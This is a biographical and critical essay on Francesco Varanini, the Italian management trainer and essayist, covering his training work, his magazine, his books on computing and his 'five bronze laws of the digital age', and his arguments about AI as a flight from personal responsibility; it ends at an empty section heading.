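# Francesco Varanini: Italian management trainer, essayist and critic of digital technology

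## Career in management training, publishing and teaching

Francesco Varanini is an Italian management trainer, consultant and essayist. In 2004 he founded *Persone&Conoscenze* ("People and Knowledge"), a monthly magazine for personnel managers, and went on to direct it. He is president of Assoetica, an Italian association for ethical and responsible conduct. He has written two critical books on digital technology, *Le cinque leggi bronzee dell'era digitale* ("The five bronze laws of the digital age", 2020) and *Splendori e miserie delle intelligenze artificiali* ("Splendours and miseries of artificial intelligences"). He came to the subject through anthropology, a company career and many years in the classroom.

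The outline of Varanini's career comes mostly from short biographical notes in the conference programmes of ESTE, the Milan firm that publishes *Persone&Conoscenze*. According to ESTE's *Convivio Risorse Umane e non Umane* (2012), he took a degree in political science, worked for some years as an anthropologist in Latin America, and then spent more than a decade at a large company, where he held posts of responsibility in personnel, organisation, information systems and marketing. He then worked as a consultant and trainer, in particular on projects of cultural and technological change. The note does not name his university or the company, and the only date it gives is 2004. ESTE (2016) and ESTE (2018) reprinted it nearly word for word, so the three versions count as a single source, probably Varanini himself.

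### Ecuador

Around the mid-1970s, Varanini travelled by boat and canoe up the rivers of Esmeraldas, in Ecuador, to Santo Domingo de Onzole, a village of about 250 Afro-Ecuadorian inhabitants, and stayed for several months. He describes the trip in an essay for *Tecnologie per una nuova economia*, a collection from the Swiss Federal University for Vocational Education and Training. While he was there, he received a commission to run a pilot literacy course.

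Two people in the village could read. Varanini held classes after dark, when he started the generator in one of the huts. Mostly women came, since the men preferred to listen to football on the radio. The students were used to machetes and found the pencil too light, so he wrote single syllables on slips of paper. The theory that people can learn to read in a fortnight proved right, but he couldn't give them a reason to learn. The village had one worn copy of the Gospel and a few almanacs that nobody opened, and one person wrote everybody's letters.

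The women asked him to teach them *quebrados*, or fractions, instead. They knew only that pupils studied these in the sixth year of primary school, the highest level of education they could imagine. Varanini pointed out that a grandmother who can divide 47 sucres and 30 cents among eight people, and knows what is left over, has already mastered fractions. The women disliked hearing this because they did not want the subject to be so ordinary. He dropped the reading lessons and taught fractions. More than forty years later, he still held to the rule he drew from the episode, that a trainer's first job is to awaken the pleasure of learning, because the memory of one happy success will help a person learn the next subject. Varanini is the only source for this story. He thought the women would be able to learn to read once they needed to, but he does not report whether any of them did.

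Varanini also wrote about this stretch of river in his literary work. *Viaggio letterario in America Latina* ("A literary journey through Latin America"), published by Marsilio and then by Ipoc in 2010, has a chapter on the novelist Adalberto Ortiz and the Black novel. Varanini refers readers to it for a description of the village's world.

### Formazione and company life

Varanini seems to have been working in a company by about 1978, since he wrote in October 2008 that he had met Massimo Reggiani at work and had known him for thirty years. He wrote this in an editorial in memory of Reggiani, a fellow trainer who had died the month before. ESTE reprinted the editorial in Reggiani (2016), *Strana gente i formatori* ("Strange people, trainers"), a posthumous collection of Reggiani's columns and articles, and Varanini added a preface.

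Both men worked in *formazione*, the Italian term for the training of employees and managers. The field includes technical courses, but Varanini's own practice leaned towards motivation and behaviour. In the preface, he uses Reggiani's career to outline the field's history. By his account, Italian companies in the late 1970s and early 1980s treated formazione as a strategic investment and spent on it willingly, expecting it to spread a business culture and bring out people's abilities. In the 1990s, clients became more demanding and budgets shrank. By 2016, Varanini thought new technology, constant reorganisation and looming job cuts had made training more necessary, yet companies wanted immediate results for less money. He gives no spending figures, and the period he describes most favourably coincides with the start of his and Reggiani's careers, so his account may be somewhat nostalgic.

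The 2008 editorial is more personal. Varanini and Reggiani took a course for trainers together, had the same bosses, and made a "hallucinatory, humiliating" trip to Grosseto that Varanini leaves unexplained. At a difficult point in Varanini's career, Reggiani gave him practical help. Varanini thought Reggiani might have preferred to spend his life studying and writing, away from business. He calls business instructive because it is pragmatic, but often arid, deaf to emotion, closed to humour and far from ethics. He adds that people come across their work by chance, and that it matters that they learn to love it. Some of this also seems to describe Varanini himself, who went from an Ecuadorian river to the personnel office.

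Varanini responded to the demand for quick results in a debate at a Milan conference in October 2016, for which ESTE printed his argument. He agreed that training is wasted time when a manager measures it against urgent tasks and the expectations of superiors. But he argued that this time is worth spending, because only someone who stops concentrating on a task can notice another way of doing it, or a new line of business. In 2018 ESTE had him speak in Rome on training as contemplation, starting from Kant's call to use one's own intelligence without another person's guidance. Neither talk offers a way to tell when time away from a task is useful and when it is simply wasted, so both would be of limited help to a personnel director who has to defend a budget.

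One of the classroom cases in the Swiss essay dates from the early 2000s, when Varanini worked with a firm of about eighty employees in an isolated part of central Italy. The firm, a former joinery, made parts from composite materials. Its owner had counted 657 hours lost to mistakes that year, up from 464 the year before, and wanted a course that would increase individual responsibility. The firm had also just dismissed a worker for sleeping on the night shift, on the evidence of a photograph.

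The classes remained uneasy, whatever the subject, until a clerk interrupted one to tell Varanini what the whole town knew. The night shift had too little work, and the workforce had split into two factions, one of which included the owner's idle nephew. The dismissed man, perhaps the most capable worker in the plant, had finished his pieces early and lain down beside his machine in plain view, and someone from the other faction took the picture. Most people thought the dismissal unjust, and no lesson on responsibility would take hold while they did. Varanini does not claim to have resolved the situation, but he argues that a trainer has to hear what people are leaving out, and admits that trainers sometimes ignore the signs out of loyalty to the programme.

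Varanini was once teaching sixty graduates from countries as far apart as Angola and Kazakhstan at a business school when he picked a coin off the floor and asked how each of them would say "coin". They passed it around and began telling one another where they came from. The course went well, and its director remained convinced that Varanini had planted the coin. On 11 September 2001 he was teaching when a participant received a text message about a plane in New York. He put the syllabus aside so the group could spend the afternoon trying to understand the news, and he has not asked a class to switch off its phones since.

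He concludes that people should be trained one at a time. Schools still teach classes of ten or twenty, he suggests, much as printers once had to print a thousand copies of a book to cover their costs. Printers can now produce a single copy to order, and Varanini thinks schools could do something similar, with the web as a library and occasional meetings for companionship. He answers the objection about cost by saying that a school can set its budget first and then choose whether to spend it on groups or individuals. That is possible, but each learner might then get only one-twentieth of a teacher's time, and he doesn't compare the results of the two approaches.

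In the essay's last proposal, Varanini imagines a school that registers every small act of learning as it happens. His model is blockchain, a chain of records that nobody can alter afterwards. He contrasts it with the database, which he says accepts only what somebody has described in advance. An ordinary database can also log small events, so the contrast works better as an image of planned and unplanned learning than as advice on software.

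### The magazine and the universities

Varanini had a regular place for arguments of this kind in *Persone&Conoscenze*. Its publisher, ESTE, founded by the management consultant Pietro Gennaro in 1955, already had one magazine on business innovation and another on organisation theory. The new magazine was for heads of personnel and anyone else who managed people in a complex organisation, from the owner to the head of information systems. Training was a constant subject. Reggiani had a column in every issue from the first until the middle of 2008, with subjects including the professionalism of the night porter and the place of shy people.

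Varanini also designed the content of the magazine's travelling conference, *Risorse Umane e non Umane* ("Human and non-human resources"), whose 2011 meetings drew 1,845 people from 1,136 companies. Speakers at the two-day Milan meeting in June 2012 included the founder of a poultry business, a general from a NATO corps, a violinist, a competitive free diver and a scholar of biblical interpretation. Varanini wrote in the programme that personnel directors did not need lecturers from the usual business schools or American strategy consultants to tell them what to do. The event's ten sponsors supplied ten of the 27 announced sessions.

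In 2018 ESTE still listed him as the magazine's *direttore responsabile*, the editor legally responsible for a publication under Italian press law. The Swiss collection, which discusses the pandemic and so dates from 2020 at the earliest, also lists him as the magazine's current director. It is uncertain whether he still holds the post.

Alongside this work, he taught at the University of Pisa on the degree course in *Informatica Umanistica*, which combines computing and the humanities. He had experience in both fields, having managed information systems and written a book on Latin American novels. According to ESTE's notes, he was teaching at Pisa in 2012, 2016 and 2018, and according to SFUVET he also taught at the University of Udine. None of these sources gives his subject.

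### Novels for managers

For the 2012 conferences, Varanini chose the theme of the company as a "network of stories". In this view, everyone in a firm, from the chief executive to the factory worker, describes it from their own position, and the firm functions if people can tell their part well and are willing to listen to the others. The personnel director's task is to stitch these accounts together. Varanini calls the director "the one who sews the song", the literal meaning of the Greek *rhapsode*, a reciter of epic poetry. He first applied the phrase to trainers, in a 2008 article that he reprinted in *Le vie della formazione* ("The ways of training", 2013), written with Gianluca Bocchi.

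*Romanzi per i manager* ("Novels for managers"), a book generally credited to Varanini, makes a bolder claim for literature. BookBeat's page for the book quotes its author, without giving a name, as recommending good novels, crime fiction included, by writers whose lives are also worth telling, and using them to explore subjects from marketing to personnel management and computing. The author maintains that technical language is unnecessary because novelists have already told, in more depth, what specialists write today. This is surely too strong as a general rule, since a novel can show how a reorganisation feels to people lower in the hierarchy but won't help anyone plan the next one.

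In the Swiss essay, Varanini uses a novel to ask why skilled people resist training that goes beyond their trade. He begins with Tino Faussone, the metalworker hero of Primo Levi's *La chiave a stella* (1978), who leaves the assembly line to work on cranes around the world. Faussone's technical skill gives him confidence, which then spreads to the rest of his life. Varanini thinks most people stop at the first stage and stay inside the trade they learned when young because it is comfortable.

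To show the danger in this, he turns to the Tower of Babel in Dante's treatise on the vernacular, *De vulgari eloquentia*. Dante has the builders' language break up by occupation, with one tongue for the architects and another for the men who rolled the stones. Varanini concludes that the tower failed because the trades could not talk to one another, and that the more exact a trade's language becomes, the fewer outsiders can follow it. In Dante, however, the confusion is God's punishment and only its divisions follow the trades. The most skilled workers end up speaking the most crudely, and Dante does not mention precision, so the point about specialists is Varanini's own. Varanini also corrects Levi. Faussone finds the same reassuring crane wherever he goes, but people facing digital change cannot count on anything so familiar and may have to learn new occupations from nothing, more than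 once.

He also criticised the management profession in an essay that he summarised in English on his blog *Contro il management* ("Against management"). *Managers among jellyfishes* (Varanini, 2012) begins with the manager's appearance as a social figure around 1930, in response to the financial crisis. The manager's authority came from an ability to balance the interests of investors, employees, customers, suppliers and local communities. Stakeholder theory gave that balance an academic form in the 1960s. A 1963 memo from the Stanford Research Institute defined stakeholders as the groups without whose support an organisation would cease to exist. In 1965 Igor Ansoff's *Corporate Strategy* ranked shareholders above the rest. Varanini argues that this opened the way to managers who extract value for the financial community when they should be creating it for the company.

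The essay attributes a good deal of history to one book, and the summary offers no evidence that managers changed their behaviour because of Ansoff. The second half of the essay describes a better manager, who needs "more wisdom than reason". Here Varanini draws on the Old Testament, Buddhist culture, the Trieste novelist Italo Svevo and the science-fiction writer Philip K. Dick instead of management literature. The jellyfish of the title stand for risks that control procedures almost never keep out, and a manager has to swim lightly among them.

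Varanini still contributed to the professional literature. In June 2012 Auerbach published *Projects and Complexity*, an English-language volume he edited with Walter Ginevri. He kept his literary approach when he turned to writing about computers. In *Per un dibattito sul management nell'era digitale*, a review of his 2020 book on the digital age, Baccarani, an emeritus professor of management at Verona, found the book built like a novel and thought it could serve as the basis for a film script.

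## The five laws of the digital age

Varanini came to computing as a manager in the 1980s, through his company's information systems. Mondo Digitale's *Editoriale* (2017) introduced a special issue on computing and literature that included an article by him. According to the biographical note after the article, he moved into magazine publishing, where he co-founded the weekly *Internazionale* and was its chief executive. As a consultant and trainer from the mid-1990s, he looked for "a meeting point" between the humanities and both management and computing. He taught at Pisa for twelve years. His literary criticism appears in the note as "a parallel life", though he draws on it constantly in his writing on computers.

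### *Macchine per pensare*

In 2016 Guerini e Associati published Varanini's *Macchine per pensare* ("Machines for thinking"), the first volume of a treatise on computing and the humanities. Its subtitle calls computing the continuation of philosophy by other means, a play on Clausewitz's remark about war and politics. *Human “information technology” for the prudent business*, an admiring review from the tyre company Pirelli's cultural foundation, outlines the argument. Varanini holds that we make a moral choice in deciding how far machines enter our work and relationships, and that few people are equipped to make it. In his view, technicians often don't know the history of their field, while philosophers avoid computing because they lack the technical knowledge.

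Varanini argues that computing descends from a single line of philosophy, from Descartes through Frege, Russell and Hilbert to Turing. These thinkers wanted reasoning to be exact. Frege and Russell looked for a language of unambiguous symbols, and Hilbert hoped to express all of mathematics in such a language. Turing described his abstract machine in 1936 to settle whether a mechanical procedure could decide every question in Hilbert's system, and showed that none could. Varanini complains that computing ignored Freud, Wittgenstein and Heidegger, but this overstates the history. Turing attended Wittgenstein's Cambridge lectures in 1939 and argued with him, and in 1986 the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores published a critique of artificial intelligence that drew heavily on Heidegger. The complaint is probably fairer when applied to what most engineers study.

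In the book, Varanini also identifies two opposed projects in the history of computing. The earlier one was to build a machine that makes up for human flaws by imposing control, rules and accuracy. The later one, which produced the personal computer, uses the machine's power to serve people who want to run their own lives and answer for what they do. Varanini clearly prefers the personal computer. But the projects differ in purpose, and one device can serve both. For example, an employee may write a novel in the evening on the same laptop that logs her keystrokes during the day.

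Leibniz hoped that people would one day settle disputes by saying *calculemus*, "let us calculate". Varanini proposes *narremus*, "let us tell stories", according to Giuseppe O. Longo, an information theorist and novelist who commented on Varanini's article in Mondo Digitale. Varanini himself summed up the book in Mondo Digitale by saying that narrative can reach where calculation cannot.

### Technology through its makers' lives

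The article, "Dal Minimalismo al Barocco" ("From minimalism to the baroque"), shows how Varanini works. He warns at the start that it is partisan. He compares two versions of a Raymond Carver story in which a mother orders a birthday cake from an unfriendly baker. The opening is 426 words long in one version and 224 in the other, which was edited by Gordon Lish. In the longer text the baker makes the woman uncomfortable, and she dislikes it. In the shorter one the two people have nearly vanished, leaving "the barest information".

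Varanini thinks the spare style of Lish and Carver was partly influenced by programming, which by the 1960s and 1970s had become a familiar model of writing without waste. He has no evidence that either man took anything from programmers, and Hemingway was already cutting his sentences in the 1920s. Longo also points out that a programmer can state a goal and look for the shortest code that achieves it, but a novelist who did the same might end up writing nothing.

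Varanini then goes back from Carver to Claude Shannon, the Bell engineer whose mathematical theory of communication appeared in 1948. Shannon measured the information in a signal travelling along a channel and declared the signal's meaning irrelevant to the engineering problem. He reduced the speaker and the listener to boxes at either end of a diagram, labelled "information source" and "destination", and allowed that the destination could be a person or a thing.

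Varanini is most interested in why a lover of poetry would welcome Shannon's theory. The linguist Roman Jakobson had moved among avant-garde poets in Moscow as a young man. Varanini describes him in a Manhattan hotel on 18 March 1948, at a conference on the new science of cybernetics, listening to the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and finding him too vague. Two years later, Jakobson wrote to an official at the Rockefeller Foundation that Shannon had supplied, perhaps for the first time, a real theory of meaning, even though the theory sets meaning aside. Varanini's explanation is that Jakobson could no longer bear not knowing where in a poem the poetry was, and wanted something he could measure.

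Varanini tells the story of Raffaello Brignetti, who wrote novels about the sea and whose parents kept a lighthouse on Elba. As a boy, Brignetti rowed himself to school across an inlet. Varanini thinks this image is part of the meaning of Brignetti's work, whether or not it appears in any of his books. He reads the history of technology in the same way, treating a theory that looks inevitable in a textbook as a choice somebody made, for reasons that may have been partly private.

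However, the method does little to show whether a theory is correct, and it depends on accurate biography. In a comment on Longo's own article in the issue, Varanini credits the mathematician John von Neumann with the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction, and takes it as the joke of a man who knew he was playing with fire. Historians usually credit it to the strategist Donald Brennan, who used it in the 1960s, after von Neumann's death in 1957.

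The essay ends with the Cuban poet José Lezama Lima, who called noise "blessed". Varanini sees noise as meaning that nobody has found yet, and redundancy as a form of wealth that Shannon wanted to remove. Longo, who taught information theory at Trieste, mostly sympathises but corrects him. Noise easily corrupts a message stripped of all redundancy, so engineers deliberately put some back, for instance by sending the message several times and going by the majority.

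One of Varanini's examples also counts against him. The French poet Paul Valéry quoted a line by Góngora with *rocas* ("rocks") instead of *roscas* ("coils"), which lost the image of a coiled snake. Varanini calls the misprinted line poorer. The misprint is noise in Shannon's sense, and the remedy was to restore the original message.

### What a bronze law is

Varanini's next major work, again published by Guerini, was *Le cinque leggi bronzee dell'era digitale e perché conviene trasgredirle* ("The five bronze laws of the digital age and why it pays to break them") in 2020. According to Baccarani, its untitled preface draws on two poets, Leopardi and Goethe, and two political thinkers, Lassalle and Marx, for the idea of a bronze law, a hard and lasting rule that marks the course of an age.

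The phrase can be traced to Goethe's "Das Göttliche" ("The Divine", 1783), which says that we must all complete the circle of our existence under great, eternal laws that are *ehern*, a German word meaning made of bronze and, by extension, unyielding. In the 1860s, the German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle applied the word to wages. He argued that pay always returns to what workers customarily need in their country to live and raise children, because higher pay leads to larger families and then to more competition for work. English speakers call this the iron law of wages, while Italians call it the bronze law.

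Marx scathingly remarked in his 1875 *Critique of the Gotha Programme* that nothing in the law was Lassalle's except the word, which he had borrowed from Goethe.

Leopardi's *Palinodia* (1835) contains a law of the same kind, that whoever holds power will abuse it. According to the poem, nature and fate wrote this law in adamant, and all England with its machines will not erase it. Varanini may well have had these lines in mind, since they already set a permanent law of human affairs against faith in technology.

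### The five laws

The laws are the titles of the book's central chapters. The first is *ti arrenderai a un codice straniero*, "you will surrender to a foreign code". The code is foreign because other people wrote it, in a language most users can't read. Varanini had already given a small example in Mondo Digitale of a blogger who accepts a search-optimisation tool's suggestions, and so writes first for Google's algorithm and only then for her intended readers.

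Under the law "You will prefer the machine to yourself", people surrender their private judgement and stop consulting their own memory or sense of a situation when a device offers an answer. The third law, "you will no longer be a citizen: you will be a subject or a technician", is political. Baccarani warns that people could become an undifferentiated mass under a small circle of powerful technicians and builders. In this picture, people can no longer argue about the rules as citizens, because only those who write the code have any say in them.

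That division looks less secure now than it did in 2020. Much of what a modern AI system does depends on billions of numbers set during training, which its own engineers can't read as they would read a program. The code is partly foreign to the technicians too, which strengthens the first law and makes the third less clear.

The fourth law is "you will leave government to the machine". The Italian word *governo* can mean running a household or steering a ship as well as governing a state, and Varanini likes to point out that "cybernetics" comes from the Greek for steering. The law can therefore cover a factory schedule as well as a ministry. The fifth law, "you will want to be a machine", goes furthest because it concerns desire. Someone who sees human judgement as a defective version of computation might reasonably want to be rid of it.

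The book's subtitle tells readers to break these laws, which raises doubt about whether they are laws at all, since a person can break a traffic law but not the law of gravity. Marx made a similar point against Lassalle, whose law rested on Malthus's theory of population. If that theory were true, Marx argued, abolishing wage labour would change nothing, because the law would hold in every kind of society. Varanini's laws raise the same problem. If human nature makes us surrender to machines, his advice is useless. If the cause is the way companies design and sell the machines, people can resist, but the word "law" then overstates what is only a tendency.

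Goethe's poem offers Varanini a way out of the laws. After describing unyielding laws, Goethe writes that only human beings can do the impossible, because they distinguish, choose and judge. Varanini titles his last chapter with the same three verbs, reordered: "distinguere, giudicare, scegliere". On this reading, the laws hold for people who follow the machine without judging, and anyone who stops to judge is already breaking them. This is coherent, but it makes the laws hard to test, because people who don't follow the machine count as having broken the laws, not as evidence against them. The book is better read as a warning. Baccarani's summary supports this, since he writes of *possible* effects on people who *might* gradually lose their independence.

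It is also unclear whom the laws describe. "You will surrender" can be a prediction or an order, and the Italian future tense allows both, as it does in the first commandment. According to Baccarani, the book investigates the choices of experts who worked on digital technology, set against their personal histories. That is good evidence of what designers wanted, but it would take studies of users to show that they have come to prefer machines to themselves. On users, Baccarani appeals to experience, saying that anyone who examines their own use of digital devices will notice their dependence growing. Many readers will agree, but noticing this habit doesn't show that they have lost their citizenship.

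### Homo digitalis and Homo sapiens

Near the end of the book, Varanini contrasts two types of person. *Homo digitalis* reduces the effort of knowing to asking a machine questions, trusts the algorithm, and deals with other people through devices. *Homo sapiens* knows there are several ways to understand the world, oneself and others, and that using machines is only one of them, and "not the best".

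Homo sapiens also takes precautions by not following every instruction from the machine, remembering that the code's contents are hidden, and avoiding the machine's constant observation as far as possible. In Baccarani's reading, the two types differ most in how they respond to complexity. Homo digitalis escapes from difficult human relationships into a simpler world behind the screen, while Homo sapiens accepts the difficulty and keeps looking for meaning in research, art and other people's company.

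These two portraits describe recognisable temptations, though most people probably give in to both in the course of a day. The claim that machines are "not the best" way of knowing is too general. It seems right for understanding why a friend has stopped calling, but a computer forecast will predict next Tuesday's weather better than a walk outside. Trust in something one can't inspect isn't peculiar to Homo digitalis either, since patients trust surgeons on much the same terms. That trust is usually reasonable because there is a record of results and somebody to complain to, so it would help to know when an algorithm has earned similar trust.

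Varanini doesn't want Homo sapiens to give up computers. He presents his positive view through Nestor, the old storyteller of the Homeric poems, who pictures each person as a traveller walking from the known to the unknown. The computer is the traveller's staff, which gives support and extends the reach and force of an action. It is also a light satchel that keeps the necessary tools to hand everywhere, and an old shoe that has moulded itself to the wearer's body, thoughts and intentions. Baccarani adds the condition that the traveller must resist machines that call for attention like the Sirens.

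The shoe is the most original of these images and the most problematic. A shoe takes the shape of a foot through wear, but software usually adapts to a person by recording what that person does, which is the kind of observation that Homo sapiens is supposed to avoid. A program that runs entirely on its owner's machine could avoid this problem, but many of the services that adapt most closely to their users don't run that way.

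The image of the staff fits poorly with the personal agents that AI companies now sell to subscribers, which came after the book. These agents can send email and make purchases through the user's own accounts without waiting for an instruction each time, whereas a staff does nothing until the traveller leans on it. An agent that buys a train ticket while its owner is asleep is closer to a servant with a set of keys, though this comparison is not Varanini's.

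The image of the staff partly fits, because the owner chose to hand over the keys and can take them back. But it assumes that the traveller decides on each step, and a traveller with a servant may only find out afterwards which way they went. The fourth law, about leaving government to the machine, describes this arrangement better.

### Baccarani's review

Baccarani praises the depth of the book's research and its bibliography, which Varanini arranged as an analytical index, with the date he consulted each online source. He finds that the book avoids both reassurance and catastrophe. Above all, he values the questions it raises, and he credits Varanini with breaking a heavy "public silence" on the subject. That phrase was perhaps a fair description of general conversation in Italy in 2021, though specialists had been arguing about the subject for years.

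Most of his own questions concern work. He writes that technology has always supported and transformed work, even through upheavals like the first industrial revolution, but had never before raised the prospect of people leaving work altogether. He asks how a society should share the wealth produced by factories that run with the lights off because only machines are inside, and what people who lose their jobs will be paid for. He also asks why unions and employers so rarely discuss this, whether the shock could exceed that of a pandemic, and whether firms would have to reinvent management. With Primo Levi in mind, he wonders whether an age of happiness without work is possible. He leaves all these questions open. They concern income and institutions, and advice to distinguish, judge and choose gives a laid-off worker little help with either.

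Baccarani admits that he knew almost nothing about the book's subject before reading it. He had thought little about it since his youth, when he read the science-fiction novels in Mondadori's *Urania* series, and otherwise knew it from films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Minority Report*. His praise is therefore good evidence of how the book affects the general reader Varanini wanted to alarm, but weaker evidence that it describes the technology and its history accurately.

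## Artificial intelligence and personal responsibility

In the years after his book on the five laws, Varanini came to argue that people use artificial intelligence to escape decisions they ought to make themselves. He began with the subject of work. In an online seminar on 8 May 2021, he started from the book and discussed what people will do once machines can do their jobs, a question close to Baccarani's.

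In the announcement *Politiche per il Lavoro Umano nell'era Digitale* ("Policies for human work in the digital age"), Varanini (2021) wrote that people and machines were becoming harder to separate, and that machines could do, or would one day be able to do, every manual job. He thought that ordinary labour policy no longer covered this situation and that people should start discussing policies for *human* work. He saw work as a "vital experience" as well as an exchange of time or knowledge for pay. Even with a guaranteed social wage, he argued, people would have to fill their free hours with commitments to avoid becoming passive consumers.

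This goes further than the advice to distinguish, judge and choose, since it recognizes that people without jobs will need an income. But the announcement includes no specific policy, and somebody would have to decide which commitments count. If the state decides, the social wage starts to look like pay for a compulsory job. If each person decides, policy may do little more than provide evening classes and workshops. Varanini also describes work more favorably than many people experience it. The man who finished his pieces early and lay down beside his machine, in the firm where Varanini once taught, probably didn't find his work a vital experience.

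### Assoetica and the later talks

Varanini gave the seminar as president of Assoetica. The association dates from 2002 and aims to spread "ethical and responsible attitudes", according to Università di Milano-Bicocca's *AI ed Etica* (2024), a notice for one of his lectures. This stated aim doesn't mention computers, but the word "attitudes" suits Varanini's approach. The announcements for his talks focus on how people should behave differently and don't mention regulators or product design.

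His next online seminar, on 7 November 2023, was about sustainable development. The title of the announcement, Varanini (2023), *Lo Sviluppo Sostenibile e l'Intelligenza Artificiale come fuga dalla responsabilità personale*, describes AI as a "flight from personal responsibility". His worry had shifted since 2021 from machines that replace manual workers to machines that make decisions and govern complex systems, the subject of his fourth law, on leaving government to the machine. He wanted people to ask how far they were willing to rely on such machines.

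By May 2024, Guerini Next had published *Splendori e miserie delle intelligenze artificiali. Alla luce dell'umana esperienza* (the subtitle means "In the light of human experience"). The title echoes Balzac's novel *Splendeurs et misères des courtisanes*, in which the young poet Lucien de Rubempré lets a criminal disguised as a priest direct his life. Lucien benefits from the man's plans until the police arrest them both, and Lucien hangs himself in his cell. The story fits Varanini's concern about people giving up their decisions, though he may not have had this part of the plot in mind.

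On 9 May 2024 he gave an open lecture at Milano-Bicocca, as part of a master's course on ethics and the management of sustainability. The university's notice opens by defining responsibility as "judging, deciding, choosing, rewarding the just, punishing the wicked, saving and healing". According to the notice, these human commitments remain even when it seems possible to hand all our burdens to machines.

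Most of the list comes from Goethe's "Das Göttliche", the poem behind the bronze laws, although the notice doesn't mention Goethe. The poem says that human beings distinguish, choose and judge, and a few lines later that they alone may (*darf*) reward the good, punish the wicked, heal and save. Varanini turns this permission into a duty. His argument depends on the change, because someone who is only permitted to act can decline without letting anybody down.

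In February 2025 Varanini was the last speaker at an online conference on *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document on artificial and human intelligence published the month before. According to the document, only a human being is truly a moral agent, which is close to Varanini's view. The programme, Università di Torino's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), lists his talk as "Ancient knowledge and innovation: what wisdom for the future?" but includes no summary, so the Bicocca definition is a better guide to his position. The philosopher Maurizio Mori, also on the programme, offered a critical reading of the document under the heading "the non-centrality of the human person".

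### Flight from responsibility

The 2023 announcement summarizes Varanini's argument. When people face problems that seem too complex for them, they become afraid. This fear leads them to put too much faith in machines that work without them, and they feel relief at handing over the decision. But people who never test themselves in unfamiliar situations become lazy and lose confidence. Eventually they may lose the ability to make the choices that sustainable development requires, and machines will make those choices instead. Varanini calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

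He gives no evidence there that fear is the first step, though this is easy to believe of climate policy. People also hand over plenty of work that doesn't frighten them. The journalist Federico Guerrini posted an extract from an article in The Conversation to the mailing list of Nexa, a research centre on the internet and society in Turin. It described staff whose software kept up with tax law for them. They lost track of what the software was doing and had no reason to keep their own knowledge current. Because the software was reliable, they also stopped checking the reports they sent out. There is no sign in the extract that they had handed the work over out of fear.

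The difference affects the remedy. Varanini recommends acting with "feet on the ground" and staying courageously open to building a future. Courage may help someone who feels unequal to a problem, but it won't do much for an employee who has seen four hundred correct reports in a row and has no reason to open the next one.

The second step concerns how people see the machines. Varanini writes that they are *presented* as able to replace human beings, which leaves open whether they can. His argument depends on the answer, because he says that people believe in the machines *too much*, and that is hard to judge without measuring how well the machines perform.

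The announcement does give an answer, in a passage that may be the organisers' own. It says that we are still far from a machine that can handle different kinds of task, adapt to unknown contexts and have feelings, and concludes that we can't escape personal responsibility. This is a weak basis for responsibility. A single AI system can now write software, summarise a contract and plan a journey, although whether it feels anything is a separate question. If human responsibility depended on the limits of machines, it would shrink as they improved. The Bicocca definition avoids this problem because it makes no claim about what machines can do.

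It is also doubtful that handing over a decision always means fleeing responsibility. Someone who is afraid of heights and hires a roofer has made a sensible choice, and remains responsible for picking a competent one. Similarly, in sustainable development, a minister can't work out in her head how much a policy will warm the planet, so she relies on computer models for the estimate and then decides what to do. She would be fleeing responsibility if she let the model's output settle how much people today should sacrifice for people in 2080, and then told voters that the computer had decided. Varanini asks about "critical thresholds" for reliance on machines. One might lie between estimating consequences and choosing among them, but the announcement doesn't say where he would set it.

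The step about laziness has better support, because the staff in The Conversation's article did lose knowledge, roughly as he predicts, even if fear was not the cause. This step is also the easiest to test, since an employer could switch the software off for a week and see what the staff still know. But the effect probably isn't inevitable. Chess players study with programs that none of them can beat, and they still think hard about chess. They have a reason to keep practising, because they have to play tournaments without the programs.

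Varanini holds that the duty to judge stays with human beings, and others in Italy have said much the same. At a debate on AI covered by VareseNews (2024), a speaker named Mari said that freedom is a commitment, and that nobody can delegate the responsibility that comes with it "to artificial things". The view also has a practical basis, because a machine can't pay damages or go to prison. If nobody answers for its decisions, an injured person has no way to seek redress.

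But "judging" can mean either working out the right answer or being responsible for it. A person can remain responsible for an answer that a machine works out, just as a hospital director is responsible for her department's work even though she doesn't read every scan. Varanini's definition doesn't distinguish between the two meanings, which makes it seem that anyone who lets a machine work out an answer has also given up responsibility for it.

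It is also unclear who should be held responsible. The 2023 announcement is about people who hand decisions over to a system, but other people built that system. *Una responsabilità che forse abbiamo trascurato* ("A responsibility we have perhaps neglected"), a July 2026 post on the Nexa list, raises the question of whether the problem begins when a model explains how to get around a rule or when somebody builds a system that can give that answer. Varanini could easily extend his argument to designers, whose choices he studied at length in the 2020 book. The phrase "personal responsibility" tends to put the burden on the user, who usually knows least about how the system works.

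### Attardi's view

In May 2026, Giuseppe Attardi, a computer scientist who taught for many years at the University of Pisa, expressed a very different view of AI on the same mailing list. He was responding to an open letter promoted by his colleague Enrico Nardelli and others, not to Varanini. The letter asked academics to explain to the public what AI systems are and are not. It said, for example, that the systems don't understand in the human sense and don't build models of the world as people do.

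Attardi (2026), in *Re: Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, refused to sign. He argued that nobody knows what understanding "in the human sense" is, so it makes little sense to say a system lacks it. He also thought the question irrelevant. AI systems work differently from the brain, but he didn't think this was necessarily a defect, since what matters is whether they can do the tasks we give them.

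One of the letter's backers replied that, outside mathematics, the final test is always reality. Attardi could accept that, because trying a system on a task is a way of testing it against reality. Another member of the list, Andrea Bolioli, defended the letter on grounds closer to Varanini's. He thought it was partly meant to stop non-experts from falling in love with these systems or growing stupid, and said that some could now hardly do anything without asking one.

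Attardi's test works well when people agree on what a good result is. A tax report is either correct or it isn't, so if the software gets more of them right than the staff did, the client seems to have lost nothing. The test is less useful for sustainable development, where people disagree about the goal. No score can show that a machine has correctly balanced a fishing village's income against the survival of the fish. Somebody has to set the task first, as Attardi implies when he speaks of the tasks that *we* give the systems.

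So the two views conflict less than they seem to. Attardi has his own account of responsibility. He thinks people have to master a technology to control or steer it, so he wants them to acquire the skill to build AI, and he wants Europe to set up a large public research centre for it, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. This is compatible with Varanini's wish that people keep the habit of judging. Attardi and Varanini still disagree about tasks that a machine does better than a person. By Attardi's test, the machine should probably do them. Varanini would ask what happens to the people who no longer do them, since he thinks people grow by facing difficulty. He may be right, but that is a reason to give people difficult things to do, and it doesn't show that patients or taxpayers should accept worse results so that professionals can stay in practice.

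### An invented case: acne prescriptions

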